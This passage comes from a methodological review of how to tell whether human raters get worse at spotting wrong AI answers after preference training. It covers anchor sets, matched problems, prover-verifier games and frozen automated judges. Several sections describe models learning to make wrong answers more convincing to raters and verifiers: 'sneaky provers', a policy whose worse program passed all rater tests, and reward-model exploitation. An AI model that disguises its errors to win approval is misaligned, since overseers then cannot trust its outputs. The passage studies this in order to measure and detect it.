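2. For each rater and question, choose at random which policy's answer the rater sees. This prevents the harder questions or the better raters from going mostly to one policy. No rater should see both answers to a question, because comparing them could reveal an error that the rater would otherwise miss.
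3. Hide the source by removing model names, dates and anything else that labels the policy. Raters then can't check less carefully because they have heard that the new model is better.
4. Mix the two policies' answers in random order within every session. Fatigue, drift, loss of skill and secret AI use then affect the judging of both policies at the same time, so they can't explain a difference just because one policy came later.
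5. Keep the time limit, tools, instructions and pay the same. This excludes changes in working conditions, such as the shorter time that might have caused Case B in the previous section.

Even with a fixed time limit, one policy's answers can be harder to rate than the other's. If the new answers are twice as long, raters with two minutes may read only half of each one. Under the study's stated limits, that counts as an effect of the answers, because the raters would do the same with any answer of that length.

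Tiredness could still widen the gap between the policies if it does more damage when errors are subtle. And if weeks of reading the new policy's answers make raters worse at judging everything, d′ falls for both policies, and comparing them won't reveal the decline. Many studies also can't follow these steps in full, because raters judged the old policy's answers long before the new policy existed.

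### Anchor sets and fresh panels

The anchor set, which people judge in both waves, is usually a sample of the old policy's answers. If the answers and their reference labels stay the same, a change in d′ on them must come from the raters, their working conditions or chance. But if the researchers improve their test suite between waves and relabel some of the programs, d′ can change without any rater judging differently. In the later wave, the anchors should appear unannounced among the new answers so that raters approach both the same way.

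Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items across sessions to check whether a rater is consistent. Consistency alone doesn't show that a rater can tell correct answers from wrong ones, because a rater who approves everything is perfectly consistent. The repeated items, or anchor set, need to include both correct and wrong answers, with reference labels, so that researchers can calculate d′ in each wave.

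A fresh panel of raters, who have never judged the new policy's answers, judges old and new answers under the same conditions as the experienced panel. If the fresh panel does just as badly on the new answers, experience with the new policy can't have caused the experienced panel's poor results. If the fresh panel does clearly better, the experienced raters have probably picked up a bad habit or lost some skill.

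This comparison works only if the two panels were alike to begin with. The safest way to ensure this is to recruit everyone at the start and hold a random part of the group in reserve. A panel recruited later, or on another platform, may differ for the reasons that Xu and Malkin's survey illustrates. Even a reserve panel is fresh only to this policy, because its members may have used other AI systems every day in the meantime. A decline that affects everyone would lower both panels' scores, so the reserve panel should also judge some anchors at the start. An unchanged automated judge can serve as a further control.

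When every panel judges every set of answers, the design is called crossed. Each step removes or tests a different explanation:

| Explanation for the fall | Step that addresses it |
|---|---|
| Different people did the rating | Same raters for both policies |
| One policy had harder questions | Random assignment |
| Raters trusted the new model's name | Hidden source |
| Raters were tired or had drifted by the second wave | Interleaving |
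| Raters had less time or poorer tools | Fixed conditions |
| Raters became worse at judging in general | Anchor set |
| Experience with the new policy made raters worse | Fresh panel |

### Dividing the fall

Suppose a study has an anchor set and gets these values of d′:

| | Old answers | New answers |
|---|---|---|
| First wave | 1.41 | not measured |
| Later wave | 1.31 | 0.71 |

A study without anchors would report only that d′ fell from 1.41 to 0.71, a drop of 0.70. Anchors let us split that drop between the raters and the answers. On the same old answers, d′ fell by 0.10 between the waves, so about 0.10 of the drop comes from a change in the raters. Within the later wave, the same raters' d′ was 0.60 lower on the new answers than on the old ones, so about 0.60 comes from the change in the answers.

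This division assumes that the two effects add, so the raters would have lost the same 0.10 on the new answers. In the previous section's one-cue model, extra noise in the rater instead divides d′ by the same factor for both sets of answers. The raters' d′ on the old answers fell by about 7%, so on the new answers it would have fallen from 0.76 to 0.71. The raters' share would then be 0.05 and the answers' share 0.65. The difference between the two methods is small here, but it grows when both effects are large.

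The empty cell in the table matters most when the raters have lost a skill that only the new answers require. A fresh panel can stand in for the first-wave raters in that cell. If the panel scored 1.41 on the old answers and about 0.76 on the new ones, the division above would be roughly right. If it scored 1.41 and 1.35, raters new to the policy would find its answers almost as easy to judge as the old ones. Most of the 0.60 would then come from a change in the experienced raters, even though their score on the anchors barely moved.

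### How precise the division is

All of these numbers have sampling error. For independent judgments of n₁ correct and n₂ wrong answers, the usual approximation is:

variance of d′ = H(1 − H) / (n₁ φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (n₂ φ(z(F))²)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at the given point. For the neutral panel, with H at 0.76, F at 0.24 and 100 judgments of each kind, the height is 0.311 at both points and each term is about 0.019. The variance is about 0.038, so the standard error, which is its square root, is about 0.19.

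The raters' share is a difference between two such estimates, so it is less certain than either. If each wave has 100 judgments of correct anchors and 100 of wrong ones, all independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.27. The estimated loss of 0.10 then has a 95% confidence interval from a gain of 0.44 to a loss of 0.64. This result isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the raters hadn't changed, because the data are compatible with a loss almost as large as the whole drop of 0.70.

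The estimate for the answers is hardly more precise, with an interval from about 0.08 to 1.12. This is some evidence that the new answers are harder to judge, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. Estimating the raters' loss to within 0.10 either way would require about 2,900 judgments of correct anchors and 2,900 of wrong ones in each wave, which is beyond most studies' budgets. It is more realistic to decide in advance how large a loss would change the conclusion, then collect enough judgments to rule out a loss of that size.

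Real judgments are rarely independent, which usually makes the error larger. Suppose the 100 judgments of correct answers come from ten raters who all judged the same ten answers, and the 100 judgments of wrong answers were collected the same way. Verdicts on the same answer tend to agree, because some answers are easier than others. If their correlation is 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, known as the Kish design effect. Each set of 100 judgments then contains about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the standard error of d′ rises from 0.19 to about 0.37.

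Correlation among raters also reduces the effective number of raters. In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and a correlation of 0.1 within each group makes them equivalent to about 48 independent raters. The 0.1 is an assumption, because nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

Using many different answers is therefore better than having many people judge a few. *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size* reports simulations of experiments in which people judge whether speakers are lying. Speakers varied more than judges did, and experiments with few speakers risked results that would not replicate. Because the same anchors appear in both waves, much of what makes each one easy or hard to judge cancels when we subtract one d′ from the other. An analysis that resamples whole raters and whole answers,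 instead of single judgments, can account for both the clustering and this cancellation.

### How anchors fail

Raters may remember the anchors. Someone who rejected a program in March because of a missing check may reject it again in May from memory, even if they would no longer find the bug. Results on the anchors then show no loss of sensitivity when there has been one. To avoid this, a researcher can split the anchors at random into two halves, A and B. Half of the raters judge A in the first wave and B in the later one, and the others do the reverse. The panel as a whole judges both halves in both waves, but no rater sees the same answer twice.

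Raters may also recognise anchors as old without remembering them. The old policy's answers may be shorter or laid out differently, and a rater who notices may suspect a test and take more care, or expect a weaker model and reject more. Removing the model's name doesn't prevent this. A simple check is to ask raters at the end to guess which policy wrote each answer in a sample. If they guess well above chance, the source wasn't hidden, and the anchors may not show how the raters treat the new answers.

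Anchors that are too easy are the most misleading. Suppose raters catch 80% of obvious errors and approve 76% of correct answers in both waves, but the share of subtle errors they catch falls from 60% to 30%. The table shows the effect on a set of anchors in which one wrong answer in ten has a subtle error, and on a set of new answers in which nine in ten do.

| | F with the original skill | F after the loss | d′ with the original skill | d′ after the loss |
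|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors (10% subtle errors) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 1.48 | 1.38 |
| New answers (90% subtle errors) | 0.38 | 0.65 | 1.01 | 0.32 |

The same loss of skill lowers measured sensitivity by 0.10 on the anchors and by 0.69 on the new answers. A researcher who relied on the anchors would attribute only 0.10 of the fall to the raters and the rest to the answers.

Easy anchors can also make sensitivity appear to fall when it hasn't. Suppose raters become stricter between waves and approve 40 of 50 correct anchors instead of 45, but approve none of 50 wrong anchors in either wave. After adding half a judgment to each cell as a correction, d′ falls from 3.57 to 3.15. Greater strictness would normally lower both H and F, but F is already zero and can't fall further, so the change in threshold looks like a loss of sensitivity.

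Thomson and colleagues, whose work Klein and Feltmate review, showed this problem in an experiment where people watched for the names of four-legged animals. Most of the other words named ordinary objects, but for one group some named animals without four legs. Sensitivity seemed to fall over time when the researchers counted every response. When they compared only responses to the two kinds of animal names, they found that people had become stricter but no less sensitive.

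For a study of preference training, researchers therefore need wrong anchors that raters sometimes approve, including many with subtle errors, and need to calculate d′ separately for those. If the old policy made too few subtle errors, researchers can plant some in its correct answers, though raters may find planted errors easier or harder to spot than the new policy's own. Only having a fresh panel judge the new policy's answers avoids that uncertainty.

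## How to tell in what way the answers became harder to judge

An anchor set and a fresh panel can show that most of a fall in d′ comes from the answers, but not how the answers changed. Wrong answers may have become more convincing. Training may have removed the errors that raters catch easily and left the subtle ones. Or correct answers may have become harder to recognise, perhaps because the policy explains them badly. A developer would want to prevent errors from becoming more convincing, whereas removing easy errors is one purpose of training.

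### What each change does to H and F

Suppose a policy answers 200 questions, 100 correctly and 100 wrongly. Raters approve 80 of the correct answers and 40 of the wrong ones, so H is 0.80, F is 0.40 and d′ is about 1.10. Of the wrong answers, 60 contain blatant errors, such as a program that crashes at once, and raters approve 12 of these (20%). The other 40 contain subtle errors, and raters approve 28 of these (70%).

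Training then corrects 40 of the answers with blatant errors and leaves the other answers unchanged. Of the 60 answers that are still wrong, 20 have blatant errors and 40 have subtle ones. Raters approve 4 of the answers with blatant errors and 28 of those with subtle errors, so F rises to 32 out of 60, or 0.53. If H stays at 0.80, d′ falls to 0.76.

No answer became more convincing, and raters now approve 32 wrong answers instead of 40. The policy also gives 140 correct answers, of which raters approve 112, so the share of approved answers that are wrong falls from 33% to 22%. Someone who relies on the raters' approval is now better off, even though d′ has fallen by almost a third.

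| | Wrong answers | H | F | d′ | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 40 |
| Errors become more convincing | 100 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 53 |
| Easy errors disappear | 60 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 32 |
| Correct answers become harder to recognise | 100 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 40 |

More convincing errors and the loss of easy errors give the same H, F and d′. Only the number of approved wrong answers differs, and a reader can calculate it if the study reports how often each policy was right. This count isn't enough when both happen together, because a policy that corrects most of its errors could still make the remaining ones more convincing.

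A study should report H separately, because a fall in H with a steady F suggests that the correct answers became harder to judge. Usually, though, both rates change. Raters who reject whatever they can't follow will lower both H and F, and raters who guess will bring both closer to 50%.

H can also fall without any correct answer becoming less clear. The 40 newly corrected answers are probably for harder problems than the 100 that the policy got right from the start. If raters approve only 70% of those 40, H falls from 0.80 to 0.77 and d′ falls further, to 0.66.

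### The same problem in medicine

Medical researchers call this kind of change the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that many diseases range from mild to severe and that tests err most on people close to the dividing line. In its invented example, a test for bacterial infection detects 97% of infections in a study that compares patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from its orthopaedic clinic, but only 72% in the general population.

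In *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009) studied how often pathologists using a microscope found the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in infected patients. With a genetic test as the reference, the pathologists found 96.2% of the infections in samples from Portugal and 66.3% in samples from Mozambique. (In medicine, "sensitivity" means this hit rate, not d′.) The same experienced pathologists examined both sets, though in different periods. Lunet and colleagues think the rates probably differed because the Mozambican infections were lighter. Among the infections that both methods detected, 20.6% were mild in Mozambique and 5.0% in Portugal.

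Those last two percentages leave out the infections that the pathologists missed, which were probably the lightest. A study of AI answers would have a similar problem if it defined a subtle error as one that raters failed to catch. Every missed error would then be subtle by definition, so subtlety couldn't explain why raters missed it. Researchers need to measure subtlety without relying on the raters' verdicts.

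### Comparing matched problems

A researcher who suspects that easy errors have disappeared can compare the policies only on problems where both gave answers with the same reference label. Wen and colleagues calculated F this way, using only questions that both policies got wrong.

In the example above, matching drops the 40 problems that training fixed. On the other 60, raters had already approved 32 of the old policy's answers, so F on the matched problems is 53% both before and after training. The apparent rise of 13 points came entirely from training removing easy errors from the later average. If the errors had become more convincing, F would have risen on the matched problems too.

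H needs to be measured the same way, using only problems that both policies got right. Otherwise, the newly corrected answers can lower H as described above.

Even when the problems are matched, the errors can differ. If the new policy makes a subtle error on each of the 20 matched problems where the old policy made a blatant one, raters approve 70% of all 60 wrong answers, and F on the matched problems rises from 53% to 70%. The errors in those 20 new answers are harder to catch, but this doesn't show that the policy learned to disguise its mistakes. For example, a program might have two bugs, one that crashes it on every input and one that matters only for empty lists. A policy that learns to avoid the crash has improved, but its program is still wrong, and raters will approve it more often.

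Wen and colleagues found that the kinds of errors changed. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote. After training, some passed all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote. In the reading task, the policy's arguments before training sometimes began in favor of one option and ended in favor of the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their fallacies were harder to see.

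Measuring how wrong each answer is helps distinguish partial progress from disguise. In one case from Wen and colleagues, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the full test suite, compared with 58.3% for the earlier policy's program, yet it passed every test the raters wrote. Partial progress can't explain why a program that is further from correct looks better to raters.

Matched problems are also unrepresentative. The ones that both policies get wrong tend to be hard, and the better the new policy is, the fewer of them there are. If one policy fails on 125 of 250 questions and the other on 50, at most 50 questions are left for calculating F.

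A more thorough design draws many answers to each problem and picks one correct and one wrong answer from each policy, so that every problem used contributes to both H and F. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) used this design for school mathematics, with 128 solutions per problem. About a third of the problems in each round were excluded because their solutions were all right or all wrong. The design also gives rare errors as much weight as typical ones, since a policy that fails a problem once in 128 attempts still contributes that one failure.

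### Sorting errors by kind

Matching does not identify the kind of error, so a study should also classify the errors. People other than the raters should do this, without knowing which policy wrote an answer or whether raters approved it. They need categories written in advance, which for programs could be "does not run", "fails on ordinary inputs" and "fails only on unusual inputs".

The researcher then calculates F within each category. In the example, raters approve 20% of blatant errors and 70% of subtle ones both before and after training, so the whole rise in F comes from the changed mix of errors.

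A real study would probably find both more convincing errors and a change in the mix of errors. Suppose raters approve 80% of the new policy's subtle errors instead of 70%. They now approve 36 of the 60 wrong answers, so F is 60%. With the old mix of errors, F would have been 44%. Of the 20-point rise from 40%, 4 points therefore come from more convincing errors and 16 from the change in mix. Calculating the effect of more convincing errors with the new mix instead attributes 7 points to them and 13 to the change in mix, so a paper should report which mix it used.

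The result depends on how errors are categorized. Training may move errors from the easier to the harder end of a broad category such as "subtle" without changing any label. Finer categories reduce this problem but leave fewer answers in each. There is also no sharp line between a more convincing error and a subtler one. A workable rule is to call an error more convincing if the policy makes the same mistake but presents it better, and to treat a different mistake as a change in the mix of errors.

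### Comparing with a policy trained on correctness

Researchers can also train a second policy from the same starting model, on the same problems and for just as long, but reward it for matching the reference labels. This policy also loses its easy errors, which should lower raters' d′ for it too. If the two policies end up about equally accurate and d′ falls much further after preference training, the reward for pleasing raters is the more likely cause. In the 2024 rater study, a policy trained on true correctness misled people far less often when it was wrong.

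Correctness training can also make answers harder to judge, so it is not a neutral baseline. It rewards a correct final answer regardless of how well the policy explains it.

Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics, rewarding only correct final answers. The model became much more accurate. Its solutions grew longer as it worked through each question in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible, although they still ended in the right answer.

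The researchers gave 75 paid judges 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was valid, without a calculator or scratch paper. The judges could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its wrong ones. They were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in training, especially for questions the model could not solve reliably. They made nearly twice as many errors on the later solutions, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). For judges who favor neither verdict, a rise in errors from 15% to 30%, for example, would roughly halve d′, from 2.07 to 1.05.

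A change in the judges probably does not explain the fall in their accuracy. The researchers assigned solutions at random, gave each judge a balance of correct and wrong ones from every stage of training, and capped the work at four hours per person. Accuracy fell even though nothing in this training rewarded the model for looking right, so a fall alone does not show that a policy has learned to persuade.

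The garbled solutions suggest that correct answers had become harder to recognise, but the judges' mean accuracy combines H and F, so it can't confirm this. The labels may also have contributed, because the paper counts a solution as correct if its final answer is right, while the instructions told judges to assess the whole solution. A judge who rejected a solution with muddled working but the right final answer would have been counted as wrong.

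Newer studies find similar effects with models as readers. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small model on 40 reasoning tasks with a reward for correct answers. They had a second model work out each answer twice, once from the reasoning alone and once from the reasoning and the question. If the reasoning is complete, seeing the question should make no difference. On 17 of the 40 tasks, the two results agreed less often after training. In a task about manipulating matrices, for example, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan. But on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, the reasoning reliably became more complete. A little supervised training on good reasoning beforehand helped. An extra reward for complete reasoning also helped, and it did not reduce accuracy.

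In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave parts of 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 models to two much weaker models and recorded how often the weaker models reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write less useful traces, with a correlation of −0.39, or −0.37 after allowing for length. There were exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the most accurate models and wrote the most useful traces. The test used only problems that all the large models had solved, so it measures how much a reader gains from correct reasoning, not how well a reader, human or machine, can tell correct reasoning from wrong.

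### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues tried to make solutions easier to check by adapting a prover-verifier game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. The verifier stood in for a human judge, and in the main experiments it was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute.

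A prompt gives the prover one of two roles. The prover earns a reward for convincing the verifier, with a correct solution in the helpful role and a wrong one in the sneaky role. In each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions from the original model and earlier provers, then train the prover against it. Solutions that fooled one verifier therefore become training data for the next.

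In the same experiment, which had 75 human judges, the helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, and the judges became better and faster at assessing its solutions. By the end, they judged its solutions about as accurately as they had judged the starting model's.

Human accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell over the rounds. In one of OpenAI's examples of how the prover's errors changed, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky solution correctly finds that Shawna is 9 but then claims that 5 times 9 is 36. In round 3, it multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 but does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. A judge can catch the round 1 error by checking one multiplication, but has to go back to the question to catch the round 3 error.

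The human evidence on sneaky solutions is weak. It comes from a pilot in which ten judges had one minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the results. They also had GPT-4 score short portions of the solutions for validity. The worst portion of each sneaky solution continued to score very low on average, while the average over all portions rose. These scores don't depend on changes in the human judges, and they suggest that later solutions still had a clear flaw but surrounded it with more sound work.

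A shift towards subtle errors is therefore not always a harmless result of improvement. In the earlier example, the mix of errors changed because the policy corrected its blatant ones, whereas the sneaky prover's mix changed because the reward favoured wrong answers that were hard to catch. The number of correct answers helps to tell these cases apart, because it rises when a policy corrects its errors but not when it only replaces blatant errors with subtle ones.

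Kirchner and colleagues also ran a version closer to preference training, which rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the prover's answer was correct. Human accuracy did not change significantly over the rounds. But this result comes from the same flawed pilot, so it is poor evidence that such a reward leaves human judgment unharmed.

### Separating solving from explaining

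Training the helpful prover to be clear limited its gain in accuracy to half that of the model trained for correctness alone, according to OpenAI. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax" and suggest reducing it by training one model to solve problems as accurately as possible and a second to turn its working into an explanation that people can check.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a solver for correctness and then froze it. A "translator" model rewrites the solver's solutions to convince a small verifier without changing the final answer. A sneaky version of the translator is given the true answer and has to write a convincing solution for a different one, which trains the verifier to catch errors.

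On 1,024 test problems, the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The combined system was right on 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a single prover trained in the ordinary game. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the ordinary prover may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. They observed that the text became shorter and better organised, but they did not test the translations on people.

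It is therefore unknown whether translation raises or lowers human d′. A clearer explanation should help raters approve the solver's correct answers. But the translator also has to defend the solver's wrong answers, and clearer text could make a mistake either easier to spot or more persuasive.

Researchers could use the same separation to find out why d′ fell, by passing both policies' answers through one translator and giving the results to raters. If d′ is still lower for the new policy, differences in presentation are probably not the main cause. The test would work only if the translator preserved each mistake as well as the final answer, and Kim and Lee's figure of 99.8% covers only the final answer.

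## Evidence from frozen judges and from lie detection

An automated judge with fixed parameters and instructions cannot get tired, pick up bad habits or drop out of a study. If such a frozen judge gets worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones when only the answers change, the cause must be the answers, their reference labels or chance. Lie-detection researchers instead separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the recording by having many people judge the same recordings and each person judge many of them.

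### One judge, fifteen sources of answers

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models answer the same questions and then judge one another's answers. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. The questions covered mathematics (2,347), college-level knowledge (1,196) and language reasoning (901). The paper calls a model that writes answers a "generator" and a model that judges them a "verifier". A verifier is given a question and an answer, but not the reference answer, and it writes out its reasoning before ending with a verdict of correct or incorrect.

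Every verifier judged answers from every generator, so we can follow one unchanged judge from the weakest generator to the strongest. Each generator answered every question 64 times. To match the questions across generators, the researchers measured H only on questions that every generator got right at least once, and F only on questions that every generator got wrong at least once. The strong generators' mistakes therefore didn't come from harder questions than the weak generators' mistakes.

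In mathematics, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B, so F rose from 0.32 to 0.83. The trend was similar in all three subjects and for nearly all verifiers. The acceptance rate for correct answers was mostly above 70% even for weaker generators and rose slightly with generator strength, approaching 100% for the strongest.

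In a human panel, a rise in both the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F would look like growing leniency. These verifiers did not change, so the shift in the criterion c came from the answers. Strong generators' answers look better to a verifier, whether they are right or wrong.

The rise in F does not by itself show that d′ fell. The table shows how far H would have had to rise, given the two values of F above, to keep d′ the same.

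| H on the weak generator's answers | d′ on those answers | H needed on the strong generator's answers for the same d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.974 |
| 0.80 | 1.31 | 0.988 |
| 0.90 | 1.75 | 0.997 |

A verifier that already accepted 90% of correct answers would have to accept almost all of them to avoid losing sensitivity. One that started at 70% could avoid the loss by reaching 97%, which is within the range Zhou and colleagues observed for strong generators. Since they describe the usual rise in H as slight, d′ probably fell for most verifiers, though by less than it would have if only F had risen.

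### Why the stronger models' errors were harder to catch

To find out what had changed, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to check 98,782 wrong answers for surface-level errors. These were self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or facts, and failures to give a final answer. The stronger the generator, the fewer of its wrong answers had such errors. In the answers the researchers read closely, strong generators made an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. Weak generators more often contradicted themselves.

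This is mainly a change in the mix of errors, one of the three kinds of harder answer described in the previous section. Matching the questions doesn't remove it. The share of the rise in F that it explains depends on how often the verifiers reject each kind of error.

Faulty reference answers could also contribute. If the reference answer to a question is wrong, a strong generator is more likely to give the correct answer, and a good verifier will approve it, which the study then records as a false alarm. But this could explain the whole rise of 51 percentage points only if at least 51% of the matched questions had wrong reference answers, which is hard to believe of widely used test sets.

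Verifiers accepted more correct answers on easy questions than on hard ones, while their rejection of wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. They tended to solve the question themselves and compare results, so when their own solution was wrong, they rejected correct answers. On hard questions, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections contained a mistake in its own solution. This supports the earlier suggestion that H can fall simply because a better policy gives correct answers to harder questions.

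Comparing results can even make d′ negative. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. No correct answer matches its own, so it rejects them all and H is 0. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over the two wrong options, it approves half of them, so F is 0.5. Zhou and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why verifiers did worse than chance on the hardest language-reasoning questions.

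When the generator was strong, replacing the small verifier Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o, a better judge, brought little benefit. In language reasoning, both verifiers rejected fewer than half of the strongest generator's wrong answers, and Qwen2.5-7B rejected more of them than GPT-4o did. The same general trend appeared with two verifiers that reason at length before answering, with a 235-billion-parameter verifier, and with different instructions.

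None of these results comes from an experiment on preference training. The generators differed in size, design and training data, and the researchers did not vary how much training rewarded human approval. The results show that a fixed judge can miss many more errors when a more capable model writes the answers. If preference training made a policy more capable, raters could also miss more of its errors, even if the policy had not learned to persuade them.

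*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also reports a large drop for an unchanged verifier. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 out of 100 at finding the first error in solutions from an older benchmark, but 37.3 on solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent competition problems. The cause is less certain here because the source of the solutions was not the only difference. The problems were also harder, and the human experts who supplied the labels used a strict standard.

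The weaker verifiers in that study marked nearly every step as correct. GPT-4.1's published averages imply that it approved about 98% of correct steps and 86% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.0. GPT-5's averages imply a d′ of about 2.4 on the same steps. The solutions therefore contained evidence of their errors that GPT-4.1 did not use.

### A frozen judge that kept working during training

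A judge can also remain accurate while a policy trains against it. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems for 100 steps of reinforcement learning. A frozen judge with about 26 billion parameters estimated the probability that each answer's final result was correct, without seeing the reference answer, and higher estimates earned higher rewards. They had adjusted the judge's estimates before training, using 1,024 labelled answers from four other models. The policy could have gained by finding wrong answers that the judge overrated.

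The judge had an AUROC of 0.956 over the 25,600 answers in the run. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. If the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width, d′ equals √2 × z(AUROC), or about 2.4.

This one figure covers the whole run, so it doesn't show whether the judge was better at the start than at the end. Agnihotri and Kapoor tracked the average reward minus the true share of correct answers, and this gap stayed between −0.04 and −0.06. But the gap can stay steady while sensitivity falls. Suppose half of the answers are correct, and the average score falls from 0.85 to 0.75 for correct answers and rises from 0.05 to 0.15 for wrong ones. The gap is −0.05 both times, although the judge has become worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

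A second run, on 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly failed, gives more direct evidence. Its reward included partial credit for sound steps. The share of wrong answers that the judge called correct (F) stayed at 9–10% throughout the 50 steps. The judge recognised 65% of correct answers over the whole run, so d′ was about 1.7. The AUROC of 0.89 implies about the same value. The same judge was less sensitive in this run than in the first, probably because the problems were harder.

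The policy in the first run did improve at mathematics. Its score on a test of 500 new problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for a policy whose reward came from the reference answers. Both policies' answers grew about 26% longer, so longer answers alone don't show that a policy has learned to exploit its judge.

Agnihotri and Kapoor trained one small policy on mathematics only, with one run per reward. The judge was much larger than the policy and rewarded apparent correctness rather than what people like. The result shows that sensitivity does not always fall, but it does not show how often preference training avoids a fall.

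Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why a frozen reward model can fail. Developers usually train the reward model on answers from the starting policy. If it cannot reproduce human preferences perfectly, it fits them best for answers like those. As the policy is trained, its answers change, and the reward model may fit preferences about the new answers poorly. Collecting more preferences about the starting policy's answers doesn't remove this problem.

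In a toy task where each action was a pair of numbers, the reward model at first ranked actions much as the true reward did. Its accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed, and the policy's true reward rose and then declined. Ackermann and colleagues also tested text summarisation, using a large reward model in place of people. They periodically retrained a smaller reward model on the original preferences, giving more weight to answers that the current policy was likely to produce. For one small policy, this method raised the share of summaries that beat a reference summary from 62.9% to 73.6%.

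The method also relaxed a penalty that limits how far the policy can move from its starting point. In a separate single-run comparison, relaxing the penalty alone raised the share from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. An outdated reward model therefore explains at most part of the improvement.

The two papers differ in the size of the judge, what it was trained to predict, the tasks and the amount of training. Any of these could explain why one judge held up and the other did not.

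### What a frozen judge can show about human raters

A researcher who finds that human d′ has fallen can have a frozen judge rate the same answers, from before and after preference training. If the judge's d′ also falls, the new answers are harder for it to judge, since it has not changed. This supports the explanation that the answers became harder to judge, but the human raters may also have become worse over the same period.

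The judge's fall in d′ doesn't show how much of the raters' fall comes from changes in the answers. Suppose d′ falls from 1.41 to 0.71 for the raters and from 2.0 to 1.5 for the judge. If the judge relies on arithmetic and the raters rely on tone, we can infer little from the judge's loss of 0.5 about how much an unchanged rater would lose, which could be anything from zero to the full 0.70.

The raters' d′ can also fall while the judge's stays the same, even if the raters have not changed. This can happen when training makes wrong answers more persuasive. A judge that solves each problem itself may be unaffected by persuasive wording, while raters who lack the time to solve the problem have to rely on the wording. A stable judge d′ is therefore not enough to show that the raters have changed, and testing them still requires an anchor set or a fresh panel.

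The reward model from the same training run is a poor choice of judge, because the policy was trained against it and may have learned to exploit weaknesses that no other reader shares. Models from the same family may also share mistakes. In the example from Zhou and colleagues, both the verifier and the stronger generator were Qwen models, although the overall trend did not depend on that pair. It is safer to use several judges from different families and to check, on the old answers, that they tend to approve the same wrong answers as people do.

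A judge is frozen only if its instructions, settings and approval cutoff stay fixed along with its parameters. A company may update its online model, so researchers should use a downloadable copy or judge both sets of answers at the same time. If they reuse verdicts from an earlier version of the judge, a difference in measured sensitivity could come from the change in the judge.

### How little lie-catchers differ

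In a typical lie-detection experiment, people watch or listen to recorded speakers and decide who is lying. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) combined results from 24,483 judges, who were right 54% of the time. They believed 61% of the true statements and 53% of the lies. If believing a true statement counts as a hit, these rates give a d′ of only about 0.20.

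In 2008 the same two researchers published a meta-analysis of how much 12,704 judges differed when assessing 6,060 speakers. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (Law, Jackson and colleagues, 2018) summarises its results. The reliability of judges' accuracy scores was 0.13, so stable differences between judges accounted for only about 13% of the variation in their scores. The reliability was 0.67 for how often judges were right about a given speaker and 0.75 for how often they believed that speaker. Judges who were better at recognising truths were no better at recognising lies (correlation −0.09).

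Law and colleagues then looked for differences that earlier experiments might have missed. They played recordings of German speakers to 123 Australian students who were not fluent in German and so had to rely on voice and appearance. They also gave a similar task to 117 native German speakers. Neither group showed stable differences in ability to detect lies.

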